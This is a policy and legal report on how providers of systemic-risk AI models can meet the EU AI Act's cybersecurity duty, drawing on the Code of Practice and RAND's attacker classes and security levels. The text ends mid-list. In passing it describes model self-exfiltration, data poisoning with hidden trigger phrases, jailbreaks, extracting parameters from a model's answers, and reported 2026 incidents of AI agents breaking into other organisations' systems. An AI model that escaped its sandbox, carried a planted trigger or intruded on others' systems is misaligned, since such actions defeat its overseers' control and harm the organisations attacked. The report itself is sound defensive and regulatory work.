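# Specifying Adequate Cybersecurity for General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk under the EU AI Act

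## What the AI Act requires and how a provider can comply

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it regulates AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a tool that screens job applications, but one chapter regulates the models those systems are built on. A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The Act treats the most capable of these models as posing "systemic risk", meaning harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large that can spread through every product built on the model. This report calls them systemic-risk models.

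Article 55 places four extra duties on providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against attack. Article 55(1)(d) sets out the last duty, which is to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model "and the physical infrastructure of the model" (*Article 55*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act). The article does not define "adequate", list controls or describe the attacker.

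The main thing to protect is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies these files can run the model without the developer's filters, usage rules or monitoring, so a theft undoes much of what the developer did to meet its other three duties.

### Who has the duty

The duty falls on the provider, which the European Commission describes in its Q&A on the Act as whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. This includes providers that offer the model for free. Internal use can also count as placing a model on the market, at least where the model is essential to a service for third parties in the EU or affects people's rights there. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models regulates only providers, so a cloud company that just rents out the machines has no Article 55 duty for its customer's model. The provider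 is responsible for the infrastructure even if it doesn't own it.

A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot know or estimate that compute and the original is a systemic-risk model, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 floating-point operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

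That number comes from Article 51, which classifies a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once training compute passes 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model, even one below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

The example provider is an invented company that trained a closed model with one trillion parameters on a rented cluster and serves it through its own interface and one cloud marketplace. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. If every parameter is active for every token, this model crosses the threshold after about 1.7 trillion tokens, far fewer than leading developers use. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of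 crossing the threshold or knowing that it will, and the Commission expects an estimate of training compute before a large training run begins. The provider should therefore know, before it has any weights to protect, that it will need Article 55 security.

A provider can contest the classification with evidence that its model falls short of the most advanced models. The obligations apply until the Commission accepts the argument. Good security does not support the challenge, because the Commission considers that mitigations make a systemic risk acceptable but do not change the model's classification.

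The number of companies this covers is uncertain. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice on safety and security wrote that they had assumed there would be only about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and asked the Commission to raise the threshold or make it easier to contest. Security expectations written for a dozen very rich companies would be a poor fit for a much larger group.

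The cybersecurity duty also applies to open-source models with systemic risk. The Act exempts providers of other open-source models from some paperwork, including technical documentation for the authorities, but it withholds those exemptions from systemic-risk models, and giving a model away still counts as placing it on the market. The sensible reading is that the duty applies in full until the weights are published, because an early leak could put an untested model into circulation. On this reading, publication then removes most of the need for protection, since nobody can steal weights that anyone may download.

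### What the recitals add

Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. They create no duties, but courts and regulators use them to interpret the articles. In this case, they contain nearly all the detail the legislators supplied.

The European Commission's *Recital 114* calls for adequate protection whether the provider offers the model on its own or embeds it in a system or product. The example provider would have to protect the copy on the cloud marketplace as well as its own interface.

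Recital 115 of the AI Act says providers should consider accidental leakage, unauthorised release, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattack, unauthorised access and theft. It suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets through operational security, written policies, established technical solutions, and digital and physical access controls. These measures should be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved", so protection that is adequate for one model may be inadequate for a more dangerous successor.

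Recital 115 also states that protection should run "along the entire model lifecycle", which is broad enough to include checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), old versions and backups. The words "if appropriate" come just before this phrase, between commas, and the grammar does not settle what they qualify. They more naturally apply to the lifecycle, so that each stage gets the protection it needs. They cannot make physical security optional, because the article itself covers physical infrastructure without any condition and a recital cannot narrow an article's requirements.

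The Act's obligations appear to apply before a model is released, although this is the stage most open to dispute. Article 55(1)(b) expressly covers risks from a model's development. The European Commission also treats the large pre-training run and all later development by the provider as one model's lifecycle, with the obligations starting when the model meets the capability condition. However, Article 3(63) says the definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. That wording is loose enough for a provider that lost a half-trained model to argue that no duty yet applied to it.

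### Three ways to show compliance

Article 55(2) lets providers comply through a code of practice, a harmonised standard, or means of their own. The duty is the same under all three, but they differ in how much the provider has to prove.

**A harmonised standard** has the strongest effect. This is a European standard made at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites it, a provider that complies with it has a presumption of conformity, which means the Commission must presume that the provider meets the obligation unless it can give reasons to conclude otherwise. The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so a standard that dealt with access to weights but not data-centre security would give no presumption about data centres.

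No harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists yet. The nearest draft, prEN 18282, concerns the cybersecurity of AI systems, and following a draft does not give a provider a presumption of conformity.

Providers may rely on a **code of practice** to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published", so the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the present code as a bridge. Following the code has a weaker legal effect than following a standard. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) notes that adherence brings no presumption of conformity. Crowell & Moring, another law firm, adds in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance either. The Commission could still, in principle,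 find a provider's security inadequate even if the provider did everything in the code.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement against providers that adhere to the code will focus on monitoring that adherence. The regulator mostly checks whether a signatory kept its commitments, without reopening what "adequate" means each time. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, also reported that signatories were expected to receive smaller fines. These benefits have some value, but they reflect how the Commission will probably behave and don't give signatories the legal position that a presumption of conformity would.

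Read literally, "until" means that the right to rely on a code ends on the day a harmonised standard appears, even if that standard covers only part of Article 55. Letting providers keep using the code for whatever the standard leaves out would make more sense, but the article does not provide for this.

**Alternative adequate means** are the route for a provider that neither adheres to an approved code nor complies with a harmonised standard. The provider must demonstrate that its own approach is adequate, and the Commission assesses the demonstration. With no agreed criteria to start from, the provider has to explain which attackers it expects, what it has done about them and why that is enough, and persuade the Commission on each point.

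### The Code of Practice and its Commitment 6

In practice, the relevant code is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Only one of its three chapters, Safety and Security, concerns Article 55, and "the Code" below means that chapter.

The Code of Practice's legal status depends on an assessment of its adequacy. Article 56(6), quoted in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, requires the AI Office (the Commission service that supervises general-purpose models) and the AI Board (representatives of the member states) to publish whether they consider that a code adequately covers Articles 53 and 55. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that the Commission and the Board have both confirmed the Code as adequate. Digital Policy Alert, a service that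 tracks regulation, reports that the Commission's opinion specifically includes the cybersecurity duty of Article 55(1)(d) among the obligations covered.

Article 56(6) also allows the Commission to approve a code by implementing act, which would give it "general validity" across the Union. In describing the Code's status, the Commission relies on the adequacy assessment, not on any such act. It clearly treats the assessment as enough, since it states that providers who sign the Code can show compliance by adhering to it. One could raise the technical objection that Article 55(2) refers to an "approved" code.

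Under Commitment 6 of the Code, signatories undertake to secure their models and physical infrastructure well enough that the systemic risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft are acceptable. This commitment applies throughout the model's lifecycle, without the recital's qualifier "if appropriate".

- Measure 6.1 has the provider define a Security Goal: a statement of which threat actors its security is meant to stop, including outsiders, insiders and any others it expects. The goal must take account of what the provider's models can do now and what it expects them to do later.
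- Measure 6.2 has the provider put in place measures that meet the goal. These include the list in the Code's Appendix 4, though a provider may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. It may also phase measures in as the model grows more capable.

This is the closest the EU framework comes to defining "adequate". Security is adequate when it stops the attackers named in the goal, and the goal is right when the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider makes both judgements first, which is a weakness of the scheme because a company that names only weak attackers will find its goal easy to meet. As partial protection against this, the provider must give the AI Office a Model Report, which describes the model's risks and safeguards, including the goal and how the measures meet it.

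Commitment 6 of the Code does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. The commitment also ends when the provider publishes the model's weights or securely deletes them. Article 55 of the Act contains neither limit, so a provider outside the Code would have to justify any such exemption itself.

Kroet (2025) counted 26 initial signatories at the start of August 2025. The European Commission now lists 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has the same cybersecurity commitments as the other signatories but must show by other means that it complies on transparency and copyright. The drafters estimated that there are 5 to 15 providers of systemic-risk models, so many of the listed companies probably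 have no such model, and we can learn little about Article 55 from their signatures.

Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi reported, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is on the list of signatories. Providers are free not to sign, but they have the same duty and must take the third route to compliance. They can still borrow the structure of Commitment 6, which would probably be wise because the Commission has already found it adequate. Like signatories, they would have to explain any departure from it.

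### Dates, powers and fines

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models placed on the market from that date. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026.

The European Commission accepts that the transition for older models could still cover a release today. It counts every version that the same provider derives from the same large pre-training run as one model, so a release under a new name may legally be an old model. Outsiders often cannot tell whether the transition covers a release, because that depends on training details that companies keep private. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises providers to work out which of their models are already subject to the rules and to record their reasons.

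The Commission acts through the AI Office, and its main powers are in three articles.

- Article 91 lets it request documents and any further information it needs to check compliance with Articles 53 and 55.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself, with access from the provider, where the information it has gathered is insufficient.
- Article 93 lets it request corrective or risk-reducing measures and, in serious cases, ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

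Article 101 adds fines for intentional or negligent breaches, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could in theory owe €600 million. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and that the same ceiling applies to a provider that ignores an information request, answers it misleadingly or obstructs an evaluation. A company with good security can therefore still be fined for giving misleading information about it. Businesses that build on a model can complain to the AI Office about its provider under Article 89(2), and a well-supported complaint may start an inquiry.

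In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient. It still sent the first formal information requests before the end of August 2026, with model security among their subjects.

The AI Office may not have enough staff to judge the answers. The Code's drafters wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found projected staffing and budgets inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A thinly staffed regulator will rely heavily on what providers write about themselves, so the quality of that writing will matter more than it should.

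### Whether the 2026 Omnibus changed the duty

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the AI Omnibus package. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50* dates the political agreement to 7 May and entry into force to 27 July, six days before enforcement was due to begin. Headlines about a delay to the AI Act refer to this package and can mislead providers of systemic-risk models.

The delay concerns high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or built into medical devices. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the main rules for these systems now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. Wilson Sonsini confirms that the adopted text does not change the August 2026 start of enforcement for general-purpose models. The cybersecurity duty, the 2027 date for older models and the maximum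 fines are also unchanged.

The Commission's Omnibus proposal sought to bring AI systems built on general-purpose models under the AI Office, and Mondaq says the office now supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model. For those systems, Article 75a lets it interview people and inspect premises. Mondaq links that power to AI systems, and says the office supervises the models themselves through information requests, evaluations, corrective measures and restrictions on availability. On this account, the AI Office may be able to inspect a company's premises because of its chatbot, but it checks the security of the data centre that holds the model's weights mainly through documents.

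## Deciding what has to be protected

The AI Office will judge a provider's security mainly from documents, so the plan they are based on should start with an inventory of what the provider has to protect. If the inventory omits a backup, nobody will choose controls for it, and if the inventory includes every computer in the company, the provider will spread its security budget too thinly.

Article 55(1)(d) requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model by what it can do and does not specify which files make it up, so the provider has to work that out. The provider can start from Recital 115, under which protection of the model "could be facilitated by securing" weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. Because securing these assets is a means of protecting the model, an algorithm or data set belongs in the inventory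 if its loss would expose the model or make it unsafe, and commercial value alone is not enough.

### What counts as the model

The weights are the core of the model, but a provider has many copies and versions of them. The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines "model" as whichever versions are relevant in context. For systemic risk, these include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any widely used version.

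Versions without safeguards are the worst to have stolen, because the thief would not have to undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. Developers keep such versions for testing. Under the Code, signatories also give outside evaluators access to them, in some cases on the evaluator's premises or on hardware that the provider supplies. The inventory must also include these copies.

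The Code's comparison applies to individual model versions, so a small or old version that is weaker than some downloadable model can fall outside Commitment 6 even if the provider's best version is still covered. The example provider should therefore list each version separately.

Appendix 4's most specific measures apply to "unreleased" parameters, but the Code does not define "unreleased". If it meant "not yet on the market", a closed model would lose those protections at launch, although its parameters would still be secret and worth stealing. Commitment 6 applies until the parameters are published or securely deleted, so "unreleased" should mean "unpublished".

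Using the weights also requires software that can load and run them. The Code's definition of exfiltration covers weights "or associated assets" but doesn't list those assets. They probably include the files that describe the model's architecture and the code that runs it, since a thief who has these can use the weights sooner.

### What counts as its physical infrastructure

The physical infrastructure includes at least the machines that store, train or run the weights and the buildings that house them. Appendix 4 supports this reading, since its physical access objective concerns "systems hosting model parameters" and the matching measure restricts entry to data centres and "other sensitive working environments". An office where engineers can access the weights from their desks fits the latter description.

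Power and cooling systems are harder to classify. The model cannot run without them, but damage to them normally stops the model without exposing it. The provider should include any of this equipment that gives an attacker a route to the weights, such as a cooling controller on the same network, and can leave the rest to its ordinary business continuity plans.

The Commission's first information requests covered this part of the duty. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the EU wanted to check both cybersecurity and the protection of physical infrastructure, and that the main concern was how companies stop people or AI from stealing the model (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, 2026).

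### Where the Code puts each threat

Recital 115 lists six threats together, but the Code divides them between two commitments.

| Threat in recital 115 | Example | Place in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental leakage | An engineer copies a checkpoint to a public folder | Commitment 6, because the glossary counts accidental leakage as an insider threat |
| Unauthorised release | An employee publishes the weights without permission | Commitment 6, by name |
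| Unauthorised access | An intruder uses a stolen login to run a version without safeguards | Commitment 6, by name |
| Theft | A criminal group copies the weights | Commitment 6, by name |
| Circumvention of safety measures | A user words a request so that the model gives an answer it should refuse (a "jailbreak") | Commitment 5, on safety mitigations |
| Cyberattack | An attacker breaks in, corrupts files or floods the service with traffic | Commitment 6, mainly where the attack leads to access, release or theft |

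Appendix 4 is narrower still. Ten of its 25 objectives deal only with unreleased parameters and access to them. One concerns tampering with training data, and none is specifically about keeping algorithms secret. The general objectives, such as controlling network access and installing software updates, protect other assets on the same systems only as a side effect.

### Whether following the Code is enough

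On one reading, a provider that follows the whole Code meets its Article 55 duties, because the Commission has found the Code adequate for that article. Commitment 6 omits circumvention of safety measures, but Commitment 5 includes it, and a signatory accepts both. Recital 115 creates no duties of its own, so a small mismatch between its list and the Code's need not matter.

On the other reading, following the Code is evidence of compliance but not conclusive, and providers must still meet Article 55 itself. The wording of the two texts supports this reading. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity without naming particular threats, whereas Commitment 6 addresses risks from unauthorised release, access and theft. A provider that failed to protect its model from being secretly altered, but not copied, could breach Article 55 even if Commitment 6 does not clearly cover such an attack.

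The second reading is better in law, although the first probably describes how the Commission will treat most signatories. Even within the Code, Appendix 4 is a minimum, because Measure 6.2 refers to it with the word "including", which the glossary defines as marking a minimum list that can be extended. If a signatory needs a measure beyond the 25 listed to stop the attackers in its Security Goal, it has to add one.

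The European Commission also says that the Code does not go beyond the scope of the Act. If so, everything in Appendix 4 falls within the Act's duties, and a provider that has not signed the Code will struggle to argue that tampering with training data, for example, is irrelevant. But a subject missing from the Code may still fall under Article 55. If such a provider adopts only Commitment 6, it would also miss jailbreaks, which recital 115 expressly mentions.

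### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers usually consider three properties of an asset. Confidentiality means that nobody can read or copy it without permission, integrity means that nobody can alter it without permission, and availability means that it works when people need it.

Article 55 does not specify whether confidentiality, integrity or availability must be protected, and the ordinary meaning of "cybersecurity" includes all three. Recital 115 emphasises confidentiality by listing leakage, release, access and theft, but it also covers integrity by listing the circumvention of safety measures. It covers availability only through the general word "cyberattacks".

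Commitment 6 is mostly about confidentiality. Appendix 4 adds some protection for integrity, with objectives against malicious code and against sabotage of training and use. It has no objective for keeping the service running. The closest provision assigns recovery after a breach to a security team.

For each asset, the provider should therefore ask what would happen if someone copied it, changed it or switched it off, and whether the result could be a systemic risk. Copying or changing the weights would be serious. The main danger with software that detects break-ins is that someone could switch it off, which would let a thief work undetected.

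### Protecting the model and protecting others from it

Article 55(1)(d) requires providers to protect the model against attackers. The danger the model poses to others falls under Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks. For example, an AI agent that breaks into another organisation's systems, as happened in several incidents in 2026, endangers others even if the model's weights never leave the provider's servers.

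In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to help with something dangerous but steals nothing, so the Code treats resistance to jailbreaks as a safety matter. If an intruder instead logs in to the provider's systems and turns off the filter that blocks dangerous answers, the harm may be the same, but Commitment 6 applies because the cause is unauthorised access. The plan therefore needs two entries for the filter, one for its resistance to jailbreaks and one for the security of the system it runs on.

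Self-exfiltration belongs under both duties because the model is the attacker and also the asset being stolen. The Code's definition of insider threats includes AI models, and Appendix 4 calls for sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a model can access.

### Training secrets that fit into a conversation

A developer's know-how, such as how it selects training data or which training method works best, can be as valuable as a finished model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, calls this know-how "algorithmic insights". It defines them as new techniques, methods or design knowledge that materially improve AI systems, excluding weights, raw data sets and public knowledge.

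The study extends RAND's earlier work on protecting weights. It draws on a literature search, interviews and a May 2025 workshop with 20 experts, who rated how feasible each attack would be for five classes of attacker. The result is a list of 44 attack vectors, or ways in. Most also apply to weights, but six are new:

- drawing secrets out of staff in conversation
- learning them from former employees
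- surveillance from outside the premises
- surveillance from inside the premises
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets

Controls that suit weights work less well for such secrets, partly because the secrets are so small. The example provider's weights take up 2 terabytes, while a one-page description of a training method takes up about 3 kilobytes. An alarm for large transfers, or a limit on how fast data can leave, may stop someone from stealing the weights but not the description.

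Research methods are also harder to contain than model weights. A company can keep weights on a few servers and ban them from laptops, which removes many routes for an attacker. But researchers have to discuss their methods, write them into code and document them, and they still know them when they leave for a competitor. RAND's main answer is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the knowledge so that few people or devices hold all of it.

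Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five cumulative insight security levels, one for each class of attacker:

- Level 1, against amateurs, adds little to basic security for weights. One addition is software that detects intrusions.
- Level 2, against opportunistic professionals, has teams share sensitive research only with those who need it and sets exit procedures for departing staff.
- Level 3, against crime groups and insiders, adds formal compartments, monitoring of staff behaviour and a ban on personal devices for AI research.
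- Level 4, against standard operations by leading state groups, adds cryptographic separation between compartments, shielded rooms and strict travel rules.
- Level 5, against the top operations of the most capable states, bans remote work on the protected secrets and keeps staff from working across the most sensitive compartments. It also lists living quarters on site.

These levels rest on expert judgement, not measured rates of theft, and the experts disagreed about the expensive measures. Some with a cybersecurity background doubted that advanced physical measures were worth the cost, while most with an intelligence background thought them essential for defending against states. The study covers only confidentiality and leaves each organisation to decide which secrets to protect.

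It is debatable whether the AI Act requires providers to protect their methods for building models. Recital 115 names algorithms, which suggests that it does, and a stolen method could help someone build an equally dangerous model without safeguards. RAND also points out that a thief can use a method to improve every model they train afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide one model. But the thief would be building a different model, and Article 55(1)(d) covers only the provider's own. A method is also of little direct use to anyone without the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, so the danger is less immediate.

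The case for protecting secrets that help an attacker run, alter or attack the provider's own model, such as the design of its safety filters, is stronger than the case for protecting methods that only save money in training. The provider may choose weaker protection for those methods. RAND accepts such differences, giving the example of a company that aims for security level 4 on weights and level 2 on insights.

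### Copying a model by asking it questions

In distillation, someone sends a model a large number of prompts, saves the replies and trains their own model to produce similar ones. The new model has different weights, but it can acquire some of the original's abilities and may lack its safeguards.

The technique is also ordinary engineering, since developers distil their own large models into cheaper ones. RAND reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about a tenth of the computing power and budget of leading American models to build V3 and R1, which competed with them on several benchmarks. RAND partly credits this to distillation from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. That does not establish that DeepSeek took anything from a competitor. The low budget is uncertain, because DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million covers only the final training run, and analysts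 put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

Attacks that reconstruct a model's actual parameters from its answers are easier to classify than distillation, because they take the asset that Commitment 6 protects. Appendix 4 suggests limiting the rate of output to reduce the risk of parameter exfiltration. Distillation copies the model's behaviour but not its parameters. A provider could call it model theft, or unauthorised access if the copier used false accounts. But when a paying customer breaks the terms of use, it seems closer to a breach of contract than to a break-in.

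Distillation therefore belongs in the arguable category. The provider should still include it. The extra effort is modest because rate limits and checks on suspicious accounts also help against jailbreaks and parameter theft.

### Poisoned data, stolen logs and outages

In a data-poisoning attack, someone plants examples in the training data so that the model learns a hidden behaviour, such as obeying a secret phrase. This is an attack on integrity, and the duty clearly covers it. Recital 115 names data sets, and Appendix 4 has signatories check training data for signs of tampering. The appendix lists that check under insider threats, but the provider should also check data it collects from public websites, where an outsider can plant text.

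Stealing logs of customer conversations is mainly a privacy breach. EU data protection law applies, and the Code says that other EU laws complement it. The theft does not normally expose the model, but some logs contain passwords or working jailbreaks, which can help an attacker get past the provider's defences. Logs that the provider uses for training also become part of its data sets, so their integrity matters.

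The cybersecurity duty does not usually cover outages. Losing a chatbot for a day can harm its users, but the Code treats a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and almost any online service can fail. Providers still cannot dismiss deliberate outages altogether, because a flood of malicious traffic is a cyberattack under recital 115. The important exception is an outage of the safeguards. If the filters or theft alarms fail while the model keeps answering, the provider has a security problem, so it should design the service to stop when these safeguards fail.

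### The example provider's asset list

The example provider can now sort its assets. For each arguable entry, it should record what it decided and why, so that it can answer the AI Office without reconstructing its reasoning.

| Asset | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Current weights, including the copy on the cloud marketplace | Clearly covered | Whoever copies them can run the model |
| Checkpoints, backups and versions without safeguards | Clearly covered | They are versions of the same model, and some are more dangerous than the public one |
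| Machines and buildings that hold the weights, including the rented cluster | Clearly covered | They are the model's physical infrastructure |
| Encryption keys and administrator accounts | Clearly covered | They open the way to the weights |
| Safety filters and the systems they run on | Clearly covered | Recital 115 names circumvention; the Code splits the work between Commitments 5 and 6 |
| Training data, against tampering | Clearly covered | Recital 115 and Appendix 4 both address it |
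| Training data, against copying | Arguable | Recital 115 names data sets, but a copy of the data is not a copy of the model |
| Architecture files and the code that runs the model | Arguable, with a strong case for inclusion | They help a thief use stolen weights |
| Training methods that staff know | Arguable | Recital 115 names algorithms, but Commitment 6 does not |
| The model's abilities, against distillation | Arguable | The copier takes behaviour and no weights |
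| Customer logs | Outside, unless they contain passwords or working jailbreaks or feed into training | Other laws protect customers' privacy |
| Uninterrupted service | Outside for ordinary faults; arguable for deliberate attacks | An outage seldom creates a systemic risk |
| Filters and theft alarms, against failure | Clearly covered | The model is exposed without them |
| Payroll and marketing systems with no route to the model | Outside | Their loss does not affect the model |

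## Setting the security goal by type of attacker

Once the provider has listed its assets, it has to decide which attackers to keep out. Signatories of the Code record that decision as their Security Goal. Much of the cost of compliance depends on this goal, because controls that stop a lone criminal may do little against an intelligence service that can prepare for a year.

### What the goal has to name

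Measure 6.1 of the Code, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, requires the security goal to cover "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". Non-state external threats are outsiders who do not work for a government, such as criminal gangs, terrorists and industrial spies. Insiders include AI models as well as staff. The measure does not mention governments, so the goal must cover them only if the provider expects them to attack.

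A provider would find it hard to defend a security goal that covers only amateur hackers. Although the measure sets no minimum skill level for outsiders, it covers non-state outsiders generally, and organised crime groups are among them.

The word "expected" is a bigger problem. Taken literally, it means that a provider that expects a foreign intelligence service to attack must aim to stop that service, whether or not it can. The provider can easily avoid this obligation by not admitting that it expects the attack. The AI Office should therefore ask how the provider chose its list of attackers, especially if the list leaves out states.

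The security goal must also reflect the model's current and expected capabilities. More capable weights are worth more to a thief and can do more harm if stolen, so more attackers are likely to target them. A model that is good at hacking also poses a greater insider threat. Expected capabilities matter because some strong defences take years to build, and providers have to start building them before a model needs them.

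Signatories already have to make the necessary forecasts. Measure 1.1 requires them to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. Measure 7.3 requires them to describe how they intend to develop the model over the next six months and what new security measures they plan. A security goal written only for the model on sale today would not take these forecasts into account.

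### RAND's five classes of attacker

The Code has no scale for measuring attackers, though its drafters at one stage borrowed one from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which examines how someone could steal a leading model's weights and what it would take to stop them. RAND reviewed published evidence and interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies, government specialists and people who study insider threats.

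RAND sorts attacks by "operational capacity" (OC), which combines skill, staff, time, money and existing infrastructure in a single scale.

| Class | Staff and time | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One capable person for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2 | One capable person for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone; skilled groups on low-priority targets |
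| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals for several months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists for a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies, in their standard operations |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, in their few top-priority operations |

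Each class includes the abilities of the classes below it. The figures are rough thresholds on a continuous scale, and the labels are only examples. The budget for an operation is an especially poor measure of a state's abilities. As RAND points out, a state can reuse tools and infrastructure it has already paid for, so one more operation costs it little.

OC3, the most mixed class, includes both employees with legitimate access, who may need no budget, and crime syndicates, which have money but must first break in. RAND groups them because stopping either takes a similar investment, even though some of the measures differ.

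### How a thief could reach the weights

RAND lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code, usually through flaws in software (four vectors)
- misusing real login details (four)
- breaking the system that controls access (four)
- going around the main defences, for instance through a badly configured server or a forgotten copy of the weights (three)
- attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers (five)
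- reaching isolated networks or picking up leaked signals (three)
- getting physical access to machines, by anything from stealth to military force (seven)
- compromising suppliers (three)
- recruiting, pressuring or planting people (five)

RAND included an attack vector in its list if it found evidence that the vector had been used, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. The list covers only theft of weights, so it leaves out training data poisoning.

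The experts then scored how feasible each vector is for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). To keep the scores comparable, RAND set a single scenario, one operation against an average technology company with basic security. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if further steps were needed. The experts gave first estimates, commented on the combined scores and discussed them in workshops, though most commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND discarded claims that contradicted documented attacks. It describes the results as a rough centre of expert opinion, not mathematical averages.

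Eight vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a provider can largely ignore them until it aims to defend against states. The experts agreed most about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers, and differed widely over physical break-ins, suppliers, human spies and what states can do. RAND warns that the scores may be too low, because states keep their best methods secret and many of their operations go undiscovered for years.

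The scores also describe a single attempt, but a determined attacker can make many. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

### What each security level demands

RAND defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), one for each class of attacker. Each level has a benchmark, a list of the minimum measures that experts think it requires. A measure against a vector goes into the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that vector. Each level also includes all the measures from the levels below it.

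- **SL1** should probably stop amateurs. It requires basic measures such as multifactor login, access logs and regular software updates, and a company gets many of them by using a modern cloud service.
- **SL2** should probably stop most opportunistic professionals. The company keeps weights on servers and off laptops, tracks every copy, manages its encryption keys centrally and pays outsiders to look for weaknesses. RAND says that insiders remain one of the biggest risks at this level.
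- **SL3** should probably stop crime syndicates and insiders. Few people can access the weights, and they do so through restricted software that makes copying difficult. The company also runs an insider-threat programme, hires an elite outside team to attack it and maintains two independent layers of security.
- **SL4** should probably stop most standard state operations. The company stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at critical points and builds the protection into specialised hardware. It uses confidential computing, vets its investors, gives its security team the power to resist commercial pressure and maintains four independent layers.
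- **SL5** aims at the top operations of the most capable states. It requires a completely isolated network for weights outside production use, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers and eight independent layers. RAND's claim is also weaker here, since an SL5 system is one that could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over the details of SL3. They disagreed more fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

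### A first draft of an SL5 standard

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and expected that companies would need help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what companies would have to start building now. It is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security specialists from AI companies, governments and data centres. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

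The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency. An overlay keeps the catalogue's text and adds settings and instructions for a particular use, so a company that already follows NIST can see what is new. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare. A complete version would build on the US Defense Department's requirements for classified cloud systems.

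Its main controls are in five areas:

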